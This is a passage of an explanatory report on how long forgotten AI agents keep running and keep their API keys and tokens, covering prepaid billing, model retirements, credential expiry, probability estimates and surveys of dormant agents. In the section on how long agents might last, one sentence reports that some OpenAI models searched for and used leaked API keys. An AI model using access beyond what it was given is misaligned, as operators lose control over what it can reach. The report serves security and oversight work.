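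Usually only the host and the model are billed separately. Hosting companies presumably switch off a rented server after enough missed payments, but there is no such deadline for an agent on a spare office computer.

### When the money runs out

Most customers pay for Claude in advance. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, credit expires a year after purchase, and a customer without credit can't call the model until somebody buys more. OpenAI's credit also lasts a year, or 180 days if the customer bought it in Japan after 13 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*.

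How long an unattended agent can run on one purchase depends on what it costs. OpenAI suggests $10 for the first purchase, which would last this long:

| Cost of the agent per day | Days until access stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 365 | The credit expires with $6.35 unspent |
| 5 cents | 200 | The credit runs out |
| 50 cents | 20 | The credit runs out |

Automatic reloading removes this limit. When the balance falls below a threshold, the provider charges the customer's card and adds more credit. OpenAI turns this on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, while Anthropic's customers have to turn it on themselves. If two operators accept the default settings and then forget their agents, the agent that uses Claude stops when the first purchase of credit runs out, while the agent that uses OpenAI's models can continue until a card payment fails.

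If a card payment fails, OpenAI emails the customer and keeps accepting requests until the balance is gone, or slightly longer, because billing lags behind use. A customer can cap the automatic purchases for each month. Once purchases reach the cap, an agent stops when the credit runs out and may start again the next month, when OpenAI can charge the card again. Cancelling a prepaid plan doesn't stop the agent at once, because OpenAI turns off reloading but lets the customer use up the remaining credit.

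The customer's whole organisation shares one credit balance, so credit that colleagues buy for a different project also funds the forgotten agent. If the agent had stopped because the balance ran out, it can start working again. Running out of credit is therefore much more likely to stop a hobbyist's only project than one of fifty programs at a company.

Large customers often pay by monthly invoice, where a forgotten agent's few dollars are hard to notice and get paid with the rest of the bill. Anthropic doesn't state in its payment guide when it cuts off a customer with an unpaid invoice. Some Claude subscriptions also include monthly API credits, which a customer claims by linking the subscription to an API account. A developer who keeps such a subscription for everyday work may go on funding an old agent without buying any credit.

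Spending limits mainly stop expensive agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of the enterprises in a VentureBeat survey couldn't stop runaway spending in real time. But an agent that costs five cents a night would stay under almost any limit, so a company with perfect spending controls could still fail to notice it.

### When the model disappears

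Programs normally specify a model by name, and providers retire old models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests for a retired Claude model fail with a 404 ("not found") error. The key is still valid and would work with a newer model, but somebody has to change the model name in the program.

Many model names include a date close to the release, so it is possible to estimate how long each model lasted:

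| Model | Date in the name | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 774 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 910 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 491 |

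Anthropic retired 11 Claude models with dates in their names between July 2025 and November 2026. Their median life was 427 days (about 14 months), and only Claude 3 Haiku lasted more than two years. An operator who set up an agent halfway through the life of a model with the median lifespan would have had about seven months before the model was retired. These dates apply to Anthropic's own service, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule for the same models.

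OpenAI has kept some models available for longer, but it is keeping GPT-5 for only 16 months. The shutdown also covers the plain name "gpt-5", so a program that leaves the date out of the model name will fail on the same day.

Before retiring a model, Anthropic and OpenAI email the customers who still use it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, which is enough time for an operator who reads the email to respond.

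Google has recently begun to handle some retirements differently. On 8 October 2026, it redirected all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for only 56 days, to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. An unattended agent that used the older model would have kept working, but on a model its operator had never chosen or tested.

Redirection doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps working. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash have gone to newer models since 1 December 2026, at the newer models' prices. The newer models don't support some older settings, so a program that still sends them may get an error. Google has shut down other models outright, including the Gemini 2.0 family on 1 June 2026.

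A published retirement date isn't always reliable either. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a developer reports that requests began to fail with a 404 before the announced date of 16 October 2026, and another user reports that their application was completely offline. These developers noticed because people depended on their programs, but nobody would have posted about an abandoned agent that failed the same day.

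### One agent over two years

Suppose the company's agent uses Claude and runs on a rented cloud server. Automatic reloading is on, and the card keeps working. The operator looks at the agent for the last time on the day Anthropic releases its model, and Anthropic retires the model after the median of 427 days. The agent can get access to Claude in three ways:

- an API key without an end date, which belongs to a service account and so doesn't depend on any employee
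- the same kind of key, but with a 30-day expiry that starts on the day of the operator's last look
- federation, in which the server proves its identity and the agent gets tokens that last an hour

The mailbox, repository and Slack tokens have no expiry date in any of the three cases. The program calls Claude first each night and quits if it gets an error, so the other tokens go unused once Claude is unavailable.

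| What happens | Key without an end date | 30-day key | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summaries stop | Day 427 | Day 30 | Day 427 |
| The agent's right to use Claude ends | Not within two years | Day 30 | Not within two years |
| Google's idleness rule ends the mailbox token | About day 610 | About day 213 | About day 610 |
| GitHub's idleness rule ends the repository token | Day 792 | Day 395 | Day 792 |
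| The Slack token ends | Not within two years | Not within two years | Not within two years |

After two years, all three agents have stopped producing anything, but the first still has a valid Claude key, GitHub token and Slack token. The second has only a valid Slack token. The third has valid GitHub and Slack tokens. It has no lasting Claude key, but the server can still get a new Claude token every night for a program that does nothing with it.

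With the 30-day key, the operator also gets an earlier reminder, on day 23, because Anthropic emails a key's creator seven days before a key of that length expires. With the other two set-ups, the first warning that the agent will stop comes when Anthropic announces the model's retirement, possibly as late as day 367.

If the program instead downloads the mail and the bug reports before it calls Claude, it keeps using both tokens every night after the model is no longer available. Neither idleness rule then applies, so the agent still downloads the company's mail a year after it last produced anything.

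The first and third set-ups differ more when a card fails. Suppose the card stops working on day 300 and the hosting company soon switches off the server. Under federation, the agent can no longer prove its identity, so its access to Claude ends within about an hour. The key without an end date stays valid after the server is gone. It won't work while the account has no credit, but if a colleague adds some, anyone with an old copy of the server's files could then use it.

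The first and third set-ups could still be producing summaries on day 730 if the provider redirected the agent's requests to a newer model and the program could handle the change.

### The odds of keeping several credentials

An agent that needs five credentials is more fragile than one that needs two. If each credential has a chance *p* of lasting a year, and what happens to one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all *n* of them last is:

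p^n

The chance that at least one of them lasts is much higher:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 90% chance per credential each year, the results are:

| Credentials | All last one year | All last two years | At least one lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 66% | 96% |
| 5 | 59% | 35% | 99.98% |

The agent works only if all of its credentials are valid, so each service it depends on lowers its chance of working. But having more credentials also makes it less likely that all of them have expired or been revoked, which a company needs to confirm before it can be sure no access remains.

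In practice the credentials aren't independent. One card may pay for both the host and the model, and one employee's account may cover the mailbox, the repository and the chat. If the card and the account each have a 90% chance of lasting the year, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all five credentials last is 81%, compared with 59% if each had an independent 90% chance. The chance that at least one lasts falls from 99.999% to 99%, because a single event can end several at once.

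The 90% is illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the rate for agents' credentials. It happens to be close to the 91.4% of old leaked keys in GitGuardian's data that stayed valid from January 2025 to January 2026, but those keys had already lasted for years.

A constant rate is also wrong for models. Anthropic promises to keep its current models available for about a year, so the risk of retirement is close to zero at first and then rises quickly. Only one of the 11 retired Claude models was still available two years after the date in its name. If the other four credentials each have an 81% chance of lasting two years, the chance that an agent set up at the model's launch still works after two years is about 4% (0.81^4 × 1/11), far below the 35% in the table.

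### How long an unattended agent might last

Some agents could plausibly run for years. The most likely to last is one that costs a few cents a night, shares an account with projects people still care about, and has a key that doesn't expire or gets its tokens through federation. Its nightly requests keep it from being shut off for inactivity. A language model can also cope with small changes that would stop an ordinary program, such as a renamed spreadsheet column. An agent may not be limited to the credentials its operator gave it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had used leaked API keys (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

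But many changes need a person with access to the agent's settings. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make, warned customers that any automation calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to open each affected automation and choose another model. An automation whose owner had left the company would presumably have failed that week.

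Providers also change the way programs communicate with their models. On 6 May 2026, Google announced a new format for one of its interfaces and said it would remove the old one on 8 June, 33 days later. OpenAI said that on 30 November 2026 it would shut down Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, and end access to the prompts that customers had stored on its servers. An agent that relied on those prompts would lose its instructions even if its key and model still worked and its account had credit.

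An agent that uses an employee's personal key can also stop when that employee leaves, though one with a service account's key can't.

An agent that calls a Claude model by name seems unlikely to keep working unattended for two years. One that uses Gemini seems more likely to, if Google keeps redirecting requests. An agent that runs a downloaded model on the operator's own computer needs no model provider, so neither prepaid credit nor a retirement date would stop it. Even after an agent stops working, its keys may remain valid, because neither an empty balance nor a retired model invalidates them.

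### Agents that companies have lost track of

The available surveys mostly describe agents that have stopped running. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study in which Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on hadn't run in the past 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days. The 180-day figure is the safer measure of neglect because some agents run only once a quarter.

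All of these dormant agents kept their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, blames this on the fact that nobody in most companies is responsible for removing unused agents. This fits the two-year example, in which the agent stops working long before its last credential ends. The other 24% had run recently, but the figures don't show how many were doing work that anyone still wanted.

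The 76% also overstates how often people forget agents, for the same reason that scans for live keys find mostly long-lived ones. Suppose a company creates 100 agents a year and uses each for a month, after which staff remove 90 and forget 10. After three years, it has about 30 forgotten agents and only eight in use. A survey would find 78% of its agents dormant, although staff forgot only one in ten.

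In research by Token Security, a company that sells software for managing agents' access, 65% of agentic chatbots had live credentials although nobody had ever used them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. People probably set them up as quick experiments and moved on, much like the owners of the AWS accounts that cost three cents a month.

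Dormant agents can still do harm. Pogorelec reports that people outside the company could still start about a quarter of them, which would then act with whatever access they had kept. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their settings. The true share of agents with non-expiring credentials may be higher, because companies can store them elsewhere.

In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, only 21% said that their organisation had a formal procedure for retiring AI agents. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Organisations without a formal procedure may still delete some old agents when somebody remembers.

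In the same survey, 82% of enterprises reported discovering a previously unknown agent in the past year. According to the survey's headline, these enterprises have unknown agents in their systems, but an agent is no longer unknown once discovered. The agents may not have been unattended either, because an employee may use one every day without telling the security team. The result is better evidence that security teams keep incomplete lists of agents. Of the respondents, 68% were confident that they could see their agents, yet many of them must have found one they had missed.

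An incomplete list of agents makes it hard to retire them, and activity logs may not help much. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If an abandoned agent uses an employee's login, its nightly activity may look like the employee's own work.

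Replacing keys regularly would eventually cut off forgotten agents, since nobody would give them the new keys. But 92% of organisations don't replace machine credentials every 90 days, according to a SANS Institute survey described in SC Media's *Survey*. Some of these organisations may replace them once a year, which would still end a forgotten agent's access within the example's two years.

None of these surveys followed individual agents after their operators stopped watching. They show that companies leave agents' credentials in place, but not how many agents keep working unattended or for how long.

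### How far the evidence on leaked keys applies

Repeat tests of leaked keys, such as GitGuardian's (64% still valid) and Truffle Security's (88%), cover longer periods than any survey of agents. An agent's keys often come from the same providers and also have no expiry date, and both kinds of key last mainly because nobody revokes them.

An abandoned agent's keys may last even longer if they haven't leaked, because a leak can prompt the owner or the provider to act. But the tests miss leaked keys that owners revoked at once, so their percentages of still-valid keys are probably too high. Nobody has worked out whether the two effects cancel out.

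An agent that calls a language model every night does, however, produce a bill, whereas an AWS key to an empty account costs nothing to keep. The bill may lead someone to the agent, but only if they check it. Truffle Security could read the budget settings of 2,754 AWS accounts with leaked keys and found a spending alert in only 262 of them, or 9.5%. Those accounts aren't typical, because their owners had already failed to revoke a leaked key, but operators who have abandoned an agent may well resemble those owners.

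The findings on key age are harder to apply to AI agents, because the median AWS key in Truffle's data was five years old and companies have used agents widely for only a short time. Claude keys can also be set to expire, unlike ordinary AWS access keys. Old AWS keys are therefore a good guide to how long an agent's AWS access lasts, but a poor guide to its Claude access.

The tests also don't show whether any program still uses a key, so the 64% and 88% are evidence about what an agent leaves behind, not estimates of the chance that the agent is still running.

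Warnings alone seem unlikely to end an abandoned agent's access. In August 2026, Truffle Security found 112 AWS keys that still worked under an early version of the quarantine that AWS stopped applying in 2023. AWS had therefore told the owners about the leak at least three years earlier. Emails about an expiring card or a retiring model will probably do no better if the operator has stopped reading them.
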